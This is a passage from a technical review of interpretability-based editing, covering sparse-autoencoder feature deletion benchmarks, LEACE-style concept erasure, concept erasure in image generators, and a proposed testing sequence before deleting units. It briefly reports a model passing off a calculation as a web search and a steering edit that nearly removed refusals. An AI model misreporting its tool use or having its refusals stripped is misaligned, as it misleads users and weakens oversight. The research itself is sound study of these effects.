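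Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a widely used SAE with about 65,000 features on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Deleting the ten features most closely linked to the spurious label gave an average score of 0.174, so more than four-fifths of the lost accuracy did not come back. Deleting 500 features raised the score only to 0.351. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.86 for SHIFT, since the model and tasks differ and SHIFT deleted features in several layers. But they suggest that SHIFT's success depended partly on an easy case.

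Part of the shortfall may come from the score itself. Chanin also applied the test to the artificial activations described earlier, and included a perfect dictionary made of their true directions. With ten deletions, the perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more deletions, better dictionaries tended to score worse. With 500 deletions, the correlation between the score and true quality was −0.64.

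A possible reason is that the test always deletes a fixed number of features. If that number is ten and a perfect dictionary holds the spurious concept in one feature, the other nine deletions can only remove something else. An auditor who deleted only one feature from that dictionary might do very well. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score to compare SAEs.

Despite this, the score is still used. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its new way of training SAEs scores higher than a standard baseline on Pythia-160M, regardless of the number of active features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) also uses the score, with a correction that keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that only the chosen features change. When Chanin trained four similar SAEs three times each and scored them with ten deletions, a different SAE won in each round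 of training. A higher score in one comparison is therefore weak evidence that people could delete features from the new SAE more safely.

Other researchers have deleted concepts during training. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations while fine-tuning it, so that the model would learn its new task without relying on them. Early results on tasks more complex than the biographies were promising, but the settings were artificial. Researchers have not yet shown that these methods can separate the concepts that matter most for safety, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it merely pleases the user.

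### Why a classifier is easier to edit than a general model

In most of these tests, the deleted unit fed directly into a linear classifier. The classifier's score for a class is then P · x + b, where x is the activation, P is a list of weights and b is a constant. Deleting dictionary feature i changes the score by

change = −fᵢ(x) (P · vᵢ)

The product P · vᵢ is the same for every input, and the strength fᵢ(x) is never negative. Deleting the feature therefore always shifts the score in the same direction, though by varying amounts. No later layers can compensate for the loss or turn it into a different effect. The concept bottlenecks and the convolutional classifiers work in much the same way, except that the final layer of the convolutional classifiers is retrained.

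The design of these tests therefore guarantees effect consistency, which Hoang and colleagues rarely found inside a language model. SHIFT is a partial exception because Marks and colleagues also deleted features in earlier layers, so the layers between those features and the classifier could change their outputs in response.

The narrow output also hides side effects of the deletion. The classifier in the SHIFT experiment can only output "professor" or "nurse", so its accuracy doesn't suffer if the model no longer predicts the word "née" in a woman's biography. If someone made the same deletion in a model that writes biographies, the text could change wherever the feature was active. Marks and colleagues measured how well the classifier predicted profession and gender. That was enough to evaluate a classifier, but it can't show whether the edited Pythia-70M still uses the right pronouns.

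A few of the benchmark's other tests measure wider effects. One trains a separate classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions, and deletes the features that matter most for one class. The score is the fall in that classifier's accuracy minus the average fall for the others. For the SAE that Chanin examined, the score was 0.094 with 50 deletions and 0.345 with 500. Deleting 50 features lowered accuracy on the target class by only about nine percentage points more than it did on the others, on average. Chanin found this score unreliable too, because it declined as SAEs received more training.

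Another test does run the rest of the language model. Researchers choose features that are active more often on biology texts than on Wikipedia articles, and force them to negative values whenever they become active. They then use multiple-choice questions to check whether the model has lost hazardous biological knowledge and kept its knowledge of other subjects. This is closer to what a developer does when editing a general model. But forcing a feature below zero is a stronger intervention than deleting it, the researchers don't examine the features to decide what they mean, and multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of what users ask for.

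A narrow test may be enough for a classifier with a single job. If a company uses the edited model only to sort biographies by profession, the model will process only biographies, and results on the balanced test set come close to telling the company what it needs to know. The company would need new evidence before making the same deletions in a general assistant.

It would also have to repeat its tests after training a new SAE. In Li's vision encoders, comparing two matched features' contributions to the layer predicted more accurately than comparing their directions whether deleting one had the same effect as deleting the other. Some of those predictions were still wrong, and only measuring the encoder's output revealed the errors.

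## Concept erasure and the distribution it is fitted on

A developer who can label examples can remove a concept without interpreting a unit. Given activations from texts labelled as being about men or women, an algorithm can compute what to subtract so that a classifier can no longer tell the two apart. This approach, called concept erasure, avoids the mistakes that auditors make when they read activating examples, and some versions come with a mathematical guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the labelled data, so the developer still has to extrapolate from that data to the inputs the model will receive in use.

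### Removing one classifier after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier with weight vector w to predict the concept, then projects every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors x for which ⟨x, w⟩ is zero. The classifier then gives every input the same score. A new classifier trained on the edited activations can often still predict the concept using another direction, so INLP repeats the process until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

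Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors, which give each word a fixed position regardless of context. They labelled 7,500 words as male, 7,500 as female and 7,500 as neutral. At first a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly, as expected, because the labels came from the direction between "he" and "she". After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. INLP is meant to stop only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may be able to use the gender information that remains.

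Every round of INLP also removes at least one dimension, along with anything else the model stored there. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information (such as noun or verb) from BERT. After 20 rounds had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common label. Their own method removed 17 dimensions. *Shielded Representations* (2023) adds that each projection shrinks the activations, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero.

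Concept erasure may not need many rounds of projection. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection based on the average vectors of the two groups. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did, and randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours.

### What LEACE guarantees

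A theorem in the LEACE paper explains why one projection can be enough. Let Z be 1 if an input contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and let p be the share of inputs that contain it. The covariance between one coordinate of the activation and the concept is

Cov(xᵢ, Z) = p(1 − p) × (average of xᵢ with the concept − average without it)

By the theorem, no linear classifier predicts Z better than a constant guess if and only if this covariance is zero for every coordinate, which means the average activation is the same with and without the concept.

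One direction of the proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average prediction for a group equals its prediction for the group's average activation. Under a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the average loss in a group is at least the loss of the average prediction. If both groups have the same average activation, they have the same average prediction, and always guessing that value does at least as well as the classifier. In the other direction, if the averages differ, a classifier that gives a small weight to the difference has a lower cross-entropy loss than any constant guess.

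"Better" here means a lower loss, which is not the same as higher accuracy. Suppose a coordinate is −1 on 90% of inputs with the concept and 9 on the other 10%, and is 1 on 90% of inputs without the concept and −9 on the other 10%. The coordinate averages 0 in both groups, so the theorem applies, but the rule "negative means the concept is present" is still right 90% of the time. Ordinary training minimises a convex loss, so it would not find this rule, but a later layer of the model might use it.

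Many edits make the covariance zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Subtracting the average activation, μ, centres the data. The matrix W then whitens it, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. P keeps only the part in directions correlated with the concept. W⁺ converts this part back to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from x.

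For a concept that is simply present or absent, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / cᵀΣ⁻¹c] c

Here c is the list of covariances with the concept, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit always moves x along c, and the fraction in brackets determines how far. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean 0, variances 9 and 1, and the same covariance with the concept. Plain projection along c subtracts (x₁ + x₂)/2 from each coordinate, while LEACE subtracts (x₁ + 9x₂)/10. The activation (3, 0) becomes (1.5, −1.5) under projection and (2.7, −0.3) under LEACE. Both edits make the covariance with the concept zero, but the mean squared change is 5 for projection and 1.8 for LEACE.

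Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's vectors for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared the shares of men and women in the same profession that the profession classifier labelled correctly. The gap between these shares fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. That is consistent with the theorem, which concerns averages over all the biographies rather than differences between men and women within each profession.

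When a concept is erased from several layers, each edit changes the activations that reach later layers, so a later eraser fitted on the original model no longer matches its input. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted the erasers in order, each on activations from a model in which the earlier erasers were already running. They used this method to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models.

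Removing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model evidently depends on parts of speech. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the excess to collateral damage. Even LEACE raised the errors of the two largest Pythia models to 3.57 and 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. Parts of speech are an unusually broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower ones.

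### When pooled data hides the concept

The averages in the theorem are taken over a particular dataset, and a concept can disappear from these averages while remaining easy to read in every part of the data. Suppose half of an assistant's requests are emails and half are code reviews, and half of each kind contain flattery. One coordinate of the activation has these averages:

| Kind of request | Average with flattery | Average without flattery | Covariance with flattery |
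|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 2 | −2 | +1 |
| Code reviews | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, the covariance over several kinds of input is

Cov(x, Z) = Σ_g w_g Cov_g(x, Z) + Cov(x̄_g, Z̄_g)

where w_g is the share of inputs of kind g, and Cov_g is the covariance among those inputs alone. The last term is the covariance between the average activation of each kind, x̄_g, and its share of inputs with the concept, Z̄_g. It is zero here because emails and code reviews have the same average activation, 0, and the same share of flattery. The total is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

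If no other coordinate is correlated with flattery, c is zero and LEACE leaves every activation unchanged. The theorem still holds, because no linear classifier can predict flattery from the pooled data. But among emails alone, if the values stay close to their averages, a positive coordinate nearly always indicates flattery. Later layers could use this if they can distinguish emails from code. They probably can, given how easily a linear classifier separated BERT's four corpora. A direction that flips during a conversation would create the same pattern in a mixture of short and long prompts.

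The guarantee also fails if the mixture of requests changes. If a is the share of requests that are emails, the covariance is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. At 80% emails it is 0.6, so a linear classifier can again detect flattery in the activations after erasure.

The covariances do not have to be exact opposites before erasure. Suppose emails encode flattery in one coordinate and code reviews in another, with covariances (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pooled covariance is (½, ½). If the two coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated overall, LEACE subtracts their average from each. Flattery then has a covariance of (½, −½) in emails and (−½, ½) in code reviews. These cancel in the pooled data, but flattery remains readable in each kind of text.

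In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, LEACE removes the linear signal of a yes-or-no concept from a group only if the group's covariance lies along the same line as the pooled one, or is zero. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might be hidden across a whole dataset and still be detectable among nurses. In their experiments on fair classification, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. This pushes INLP towards hiding gender within every profession, but the approach can only be used for groups that the developer has labelled.

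### When the concept is correlated with the task

An eraser can also remove something the developer wants to keep. If most nurses in the data are women, the covariance between activations and gender includes part of the difference between nurses and other professions, so erasing gender also weakens the signal for profession. According to Belrose and colleagues, Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in 2022 that INLP needlessly damages useful parts of the activations that are orthogonal to the concept. This can happen when a classifier trained to predict gender also relies on cues that merely accompany gender, which INLP then deletes.

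He and colleagues measured both kinds of failure on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. The researchers turned each image into a vector with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and fitted LEACE on part of the data.

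The table gives results on other patients as AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5. TC-LEACE is the paper's own variant of LEACE.

| What the classifier had to detect | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
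| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, better of the two types | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE damaged the diagnosis and left much of the information about tubes in place. But a linear classifier for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires, so a developer who ran only that check would have concluded that the erasure was perfect.

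The damage to the diagnosis follows from the requirement that the averages match. Suppose a linear score rises by d when a lung has collapsed, whether or not there is a tube, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of healthy lungs with and without a tube. The average is m₁ + 0.88d over all images with a tube and m₀ + 0.11d over the rest. LEACE makes these equal, so

m₁ − m₀ = 0.11d − 0.88d = −0.77d

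A collapsed lung with a tube then scores only m₀ + 0.23d, barely above a healthy lung without one, while an untreated collapsed lung scores m₀ + d. Consistent with this, the linear classifier's AUROC against healthy, tube-free lungs fell from about 0.95 to 0.61 for treated collapsed lungs, but only from 0.89 to 0.81 for untreated collapsed lungs.

He and colleagues prove that no linear eraser can avoid this conflict. If the pooled covariance is zero, the covariances within each diagnosis must cancel the covariance between diagnoses. The covariance between diagnoses is nonzero whenever the tube is associated with the diagnosis and the two diagnoses have different average activations. So some trace of the tube must remain within at least one diagnosis, unless the linear signal for the diagnosis disappears.

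SPLINCE, a 2025 method, is designed to protect the task by preserving the task's covariance with the activations. The same conflict arises because SPLINCE also sets the pooled covariance between the activations and the concept to zero. In the X-ray tests, linear classifiers retrained after SPLINCE differed from those retrained after LEACE by at most 0.009.

TC-LEACE instead removes the covariance within each diagnosis and leaves the covariance between diagnoses. This cut the linear classifier's loss on the diagnosis by 76%. Among images with the same diagnosis, tubes remained about as detectable as after LEACE. In the flattery example, TC-LEACE would remove the shared coordinate that LEACE leaves in place. However, it requires labels for both the task and the concept, with enough examples of every combination. Only about 100 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which is few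 for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions, so the guarantee held only roughly for new patients.

A simpler correction subtracts the average difference between images with and without a tube, which requires knowing the tube status of every image. That difference consists partly of the difference between diagnoses, so subtracting it moves images with tubes away from others with the same diagnosis. This made tubes easier for a neural network to detect within a diagnosis than in the unedited vectors, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the encoder.

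The X-rays are a case of strong association. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, most of them only weakly associated. TC-LEACE preserved the task better for the strongly associated pairs but made almost no difference for the others, and its advantage over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The larger problem in the photographs was the nonlinear information that LEACE left behind. Within task groups, the best classifiers kept 92% to 97% of their advantage over chance after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues suspect that hiding a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

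### Erasing concepts from image generators

Collateral damage is easier to see in a model that produces pictures. A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, while its cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt. Developers try to remove concepts from these models to stop them from producing explicit images or copying an artist's style.

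Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 responsible for a concept. They measured how strongly each cross-attention weight affected CLIP's measure of the match between picture and prompt, and selected the weights whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average. They call these weights neurons. Switching off the 23 they found for "Van Gogh" removed the style from their example pictures but also changed pictures of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic man. The model still drew dogs after they switched off the 14 they found for "dog".

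Mansi and colleagues suggest that the Van Gogh neurons also served other concepts, while information about dogs was spread over much more of the network. Their evidence is a few pictures, without counts. The number of neurons selected also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. In a separate test, they found 34 neurons at one standard deviation, 15 at two and seven at three. A lower cut-off might have removed more of the "dog" information, but it would probably have damaged other concepts more.

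*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much the units for different concepts overlap. The study selected the units that responded to each of 40 concepts from seven categories. It compared these sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The index reached 0.71 for some pairs of concepts from different categories. Two sets of six units would score this high if they shared five.

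These units are whole linear modules, each with many thousands of weights, so some overlap is expected. The selection is also noisy, since repeating it with 50 of the original 60 random seeds gave sets that scored only 0.67 to 1 against the originals. Still, Li and colleagues conclude that zeroing such units could harm several concepts at once, and their own test supports this. Over six concepts, zeroing the selected units removed the concept from 87.5% of pictures and lowered the average CLIP score for ordinary captions from 25.75 to 21.47. Fine-tuning the same units removed the concept from 96.8% of pictures and lowered the score only to 24.57.

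Erasing a concept usually does the most damage to concepts close to it. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with several methods, then generated pictures in the styles of five other artists, including Monet and Munch, and pictures of five objects, such as an apple and a bicycle. The table shows how often a detector failed to find the requested style or object.

| Method | Van Gogh's style missing | Other styles missing | Objects missing |
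|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| UCE, which recalculates attention weights | 43.5% | 12.8% | 1.1% |
| ConceptPrune, which deletes individual weights | 74.5% | 39.2% | 0.9% |
| ESD, which fine-tunes much of the model | 90.0% | 37.0% | 0.7% |
| CeFlune, the researchers' own method | 100% | 22.8% | 3.0% |
| SAeUron, which suppresses dictionary features | 100% | 54.6% | 100% |

Someone who checked only the objects would have thought that ConceptPrune and ESD did no harm. The result for SAeUron may be due more to how the researchers ran it than to dictionary features. When Mansi and colleagues compared methods for removing nudity, SAeUron's pictures matched ordinary captions almost as well as the original model's.

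Damage can also follow associations in the training data. When Mansi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to erase dogs without a term to protect other concepts, they found that this also damaged cats, but not mountains or rocks. With the protective term, they erased Van Gogh's style and then asked for various objects in that style. The score for the objects' presence fell from 0.933 to 0.817, and they traced the loss to roses, flowers and trees, which Van Gogh often painted. As with the chest tubes, removing a concept weakens whatever usually appears with it.

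Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on a larger scale in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They wrote 5,056 prompts about 79 kinds of object, some with a size, colour or material, as in "small red wooden car". Before erasure, the requested objects appeared in about 92% of pictures. Afterwards, the erased concepts still appeared in 23% to 35%, while concepts that should have remained appeared in only 53% to 68%. Erasure did more damage to concepts that were closer to the erased one.

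Erasure also failed to carry over from a general concept to specific ones. After Saha and colleagues erased a broad category such as "vehicle", the models still drew its members, such as cars, in more than 80% of cases. A developer who tested only the word "vehicle" would have thought the erasure had worked. Erasing the members one at a time removed the category more effectively than erasing them all at once. Erasing a narrow target could also affect things outside it, as when erasing "red car" affected red buses.

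Some side effects involved objects unrelated to the target. After the researchers erased "couch" from a model, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Every method they tested made such misplaced attributes more common. A test of single objects would not have revealed this problem. The prompts describe objects in a rigid format, so the rates may differ for ordinary requests.

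A developer can misjudge success by checking only the edited layer. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) selects dictionary features that are more active on the parts of pictures showing one object than on the parts showing other objects. It then adjusts the strength of the edit until a classifier on the edited layer finds the object in at most 5% of the places where it found the object before the edit. Baker notes that later layers and the prompt text can restore the object, so the paper also measures removal in the finished pictures.

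Some newer methods try to limit the damage by taking account of what should remain. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, start from a vector t that represents the target in a cross-attention layer. It may include features that other concepts need, such as the general look of a cartoon. They therefore collect the vectors of M concepts to keep as the rows of a matrix B and erase along a different direction:

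d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

Directions in which the retained concepts have large values get less weight in d, and γ controls how much less. Suppose t is (1, 1), and the retained concepts have a mean square of 4.5 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. With γ = 0.5, d is (1/5, 1/0.5) = (0.2, 2), so the edit is almost entirely in the second coordinate, which the retained concepts do not use. With a very large γ, d points in almost the same direction as t, and the retained concepts are no longer protected.

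Upman and colleagues compared this with erasing along t. When they removed Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.5 in the original model to 19.4, slightly lower than the 20.3 from erasing along t. Pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and dogs also stayed closer to the original model's. But when they removed Snoopy and Mickey together, the score for Mickey fell only from 26.6 to 22.6, compared with 19.9 from erasing along t, and this may be because protecting what cartoon characters have in common also protected part of the concept of Mickey.

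These methods also depend on a list of concepts to keep, which cannot include everything users will ask for. Mansi and colleagues gave their method 40 everyday concepts to preserve and tested whether it also protected 40 others. The match between pictures and prompts fell by 1.5% for the listed concepts and 0.7% for the others. That is encouraging for everyday objects, but most of them have little to do with the erased concept. Erasing Van Gogh's style also removed roses and trees, which suggests that a list should also include whatever usually appears with the target.

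## How to test a unit before removal, and how to narrow the edit

An engineer could object that a developer does not need to know what a unit means. The developer can delete it, run the edited model on a large set of tests, and keep the deletion if the results improve. On this view, a unit's name helps the developer choose candidates but is irrelevant to whether to delete them.

### Whether behavioural tests are enough

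A developer can test an edit and reject it if accuracy falls, without knowing what the edited unit represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) added individual dictionary features to Gemma-3-12B's activations at twice their maximum strength. One feature cut the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. Another cut its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 10.0%.

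In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight experts who had debugged an image model by changing its units. Six based their trust on the model's responses, not only on whether an explanation sounded plausible.

Testing can justify deleting a unit that is known to be mixed. By the earlier rule, deleting the flattery unit is worthwhile if spoiling a condolence letter does less than nine times as much harm as removing flattery does good. Once the funeral homes sign up, that limit falls to 0.9 times, and the company should probably restore the unit.

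Behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone ran, which is their main weakness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that a test of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The failure has about a 10% chance of appearing in the test, but it would occur ten times on average in a service that handles 100 million conversations.

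Statistical forecasting can close some of this gap. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how the highest probabilities of a bad reply grow with the number of queries, then extrapolates. In 86% of the misuse tests, forecasts made from 900 samples were within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of evaluation queries, however, so testers still need a representative sample.

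Understanding how a model works can support claims about inputs nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. More faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. But small, apparently structureless errors accumulated in the proofs, and nobody can yet prove anything comparable about deleting a unit from a general assistant.

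Evidence about what a unit in a large model means also comes from samples, so both sides have to extrapolate. Studying the unit still helps in choosing more useful samples. Zero ablation of a dictionary feature has no effect where the feature is inactive. The flattery unit is active on only 2% of requests, so deleting it can affect only about 200 of 10,000 random test requests. A hypothesis about the unit's meaning also helps testers decide what else to test. Someone who suspects that it tracks warmth will think of testing condolence letters, which a standard benchmark may not contain.

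### When consistency is necessary or sufficient

A developer needs concept consistency to claim that a deletion is safe on untested kinds of input. This matters most for a general assistant, whose users will send such inputs, and for edits that could do serious harm in rare cases.

Consistency is enough to justify deletion only if the argument's other premises also hold. A linear classifier nearly meets them, because deleting a feature always shifts the classifier's score in the same direction. If the concept is also irrelevant to every label, a developer who knows that the feature tracks only that concept can safely delete the feature.

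In a narrow product whose tests cover everything it does, an inconsistent unit may still be worth deleting, because the tests show what the deletion would harm. Consistency alone doesn't justify deletion. For example, a dosing tool may need a unit that consistently represents the patient's sex.

### A sequence of tests

The six steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so that a unit can fail early, before anyone runs the more demanding steps. Researchers have used most of them separately, but requiring all six before deleting a unit is a proposal.

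| Step | What it can reveal | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sample activations of every strength, from every kind of request | Other uses that the strongest examples hide | Published for strength; weighting kinds of request by real traffic is a proposal |
| Search for counterexamples | Uses too rare to appear in the sample | Published |
| Write inputs with the concept and similar ones without it | Low sensitivity, or a label that is too broad | Published |
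| Ablate the unit and measure the effect on each kind of request | Opposite effects that cancel in the average | Published on a small scale |
| Ablate random units of similar activity | Whether any deletion of this size would do the same | Published |
| Replay recorded traffic with and without the edit | Harm on requests that nobody thought to write | Published for whole models; a proposal for unit edits |

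The auditor should set the pass marks before seeing any results, because someone with many units and cut-offs to choose from can easily find a combination that looks good and explain it afterwards. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in language-model agents, evaluated every edit on the same new scenarios and a 50-item test of general ability, with pass marks fixed in advance.

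Ma and colleagues ran an unusually thorough search for counterexamples to supposed reasoning features, which are much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity. They inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into web text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, this made 45% to 90% of the features measurably more active.

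For the features that passed, the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what pattern each one responded to, write text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase real reasoning to avoid the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the feature to at least half of its maximum strength on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. After up to ten rounds per feature, none of the 248 features qualified as a reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down".

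Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training contributes to this. Reasoning can take many forms, while a word like "wait" stays the same. In their simplified model, the penalty for using many features suppresses the varied part and leaves the recurring word. However, the test is strict, and its counterexamples were deliberately constructed. A unit can fail it and still have high precision in deployment, so the auditor also has to estimate how often inputs like the counterexamples occur there.

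Generated inputs should include hard negatives, which resemble the concept but lack it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends hard negatives and checks that a description does not fit neighbouring features equally well. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has an agent write positive, negative, borderline and adversarial cases and report its accuracy on each type. Inputs that contain the concept also test sensitivity, as in the study by Tian and colleagues.

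*SAFER* (2025) gives a small example of measuring effects by group. It multiplied the strength of a safety feature by five in a reward model, which scores replies for use in training. In 20 pairs of ordinary chat replies, the scores of the preferred replies rose by only 0.02 on average. This suggests the feature is nearly inactive in chat, since multiplying an inactive feature by five changes nothing. But even if it was inactive in all 20 pairs, the sampling limit given earlier means it could still be active in up to 14% of such pairs.

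Without a comparison to random units, an auditor can mistake general disruption for a specific effect. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature reduced a model's refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Someone who had tested only that feature might have concluded that it controlled refusal. *CorrSteer* (2025) found that steering with randomly chosen features left accuracy on MMLU at 28.7%, near the 25% expected from guessing.

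The random units should also be about as active as the unit under test. *REINS* (2026) sets as many randomly chosen features to zero as the method it evaluates does. But most dictionary features are inactive on any given text, so deleting a few at random may change almost nothing, which would make any active unit look important by comparison. Hoang and colleagues avoided this by comparing their copying features with equally active ones.

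The last step would adapt the method Williams and colleagues used to test whole models. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time.

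The predicted rates were less reliable. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the model would pass off a calculation in its browser tool as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product.

A developer testing a deletion could replay each conversation through the same model with and without the unit. Some errors from the simulated environment would then affect both versions and cancel out. For a dictionary feature, the developer only needs to compare conversations in which the feature is active at some point in the prompt or the original reply, which would be about 20,000 in a million for the flattery unit. The conversations should be recent, because the rates of many misbehaviours varied more within one release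 than between releases. Outside auditors could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations, although predictions from it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

OpenAI's method informs decisions about releasing whole models. Guide Labs, by contrast, says its users can suppress single concepts themselves, which makes it harder for the developer to test every edit in advance.

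### Predicting side effects before the edit

Replaying traffic can only detect harms that the graders look for. Two studies from 2026 tried to predict which behaviours an edit would change, but both steered models by adding directions rather than deleting units.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three language models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness, and had another model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. Steering in random directions barely changed the scores, probably because the researchers had limited the steering strength to keep the text coherent.

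A common shortcut is to check whether the direction of an edit is close to the direction of a behaviour that should stay the same. Ong and colleagues found that this closeness explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, or 23% with the best adjustment. Closeness is also symmetric, so it cannot capture side effects that depend on which of two behaviours is edited. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

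Their own method first learns, from ordinary text, a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activation from the edited layer's. It also learns a vector r for each behaviour, which estimates from the later layer how strongly a reply shows that behaviour. The predicted side effect of adding a direction v is

⟨Wv, r⟩

For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the method predicted the sign correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was worse at predicting the size of an effect, so it is more useful for deciding which behaviours to test than for approving an edit.

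In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) predicted these side effects from properties of the dictionary feature itself, including how close its direction is to those of other features, which features are active alongside it, and how directly it affects the logits. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured how many later features changed when a feature's direction was added. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

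Duan then used the predictions to choose features for new texts. In GPT-2 Small, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia-70M, only consistency improved. In Llama, only the disturbance fell, from 0.281 to 0.209 per unit of effect. Disturbance also fell in Gemma, but by less. The most informative property differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the predictor for each one.

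These methods might carry over to deletion, because deleting a feature of strength f amounts to adding its direction with strength −f. If later layers respond roughly in proportion, the same calculation applies with the sign reversed. A proportional response is less likely for strong activations, and it should be tested before anyone relies on it. The reference data also has to be large enough. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) warns that its measure of which features are active together is unreliable because many features were never active on its 99 reference prompts.

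### Edits that act only under a condition

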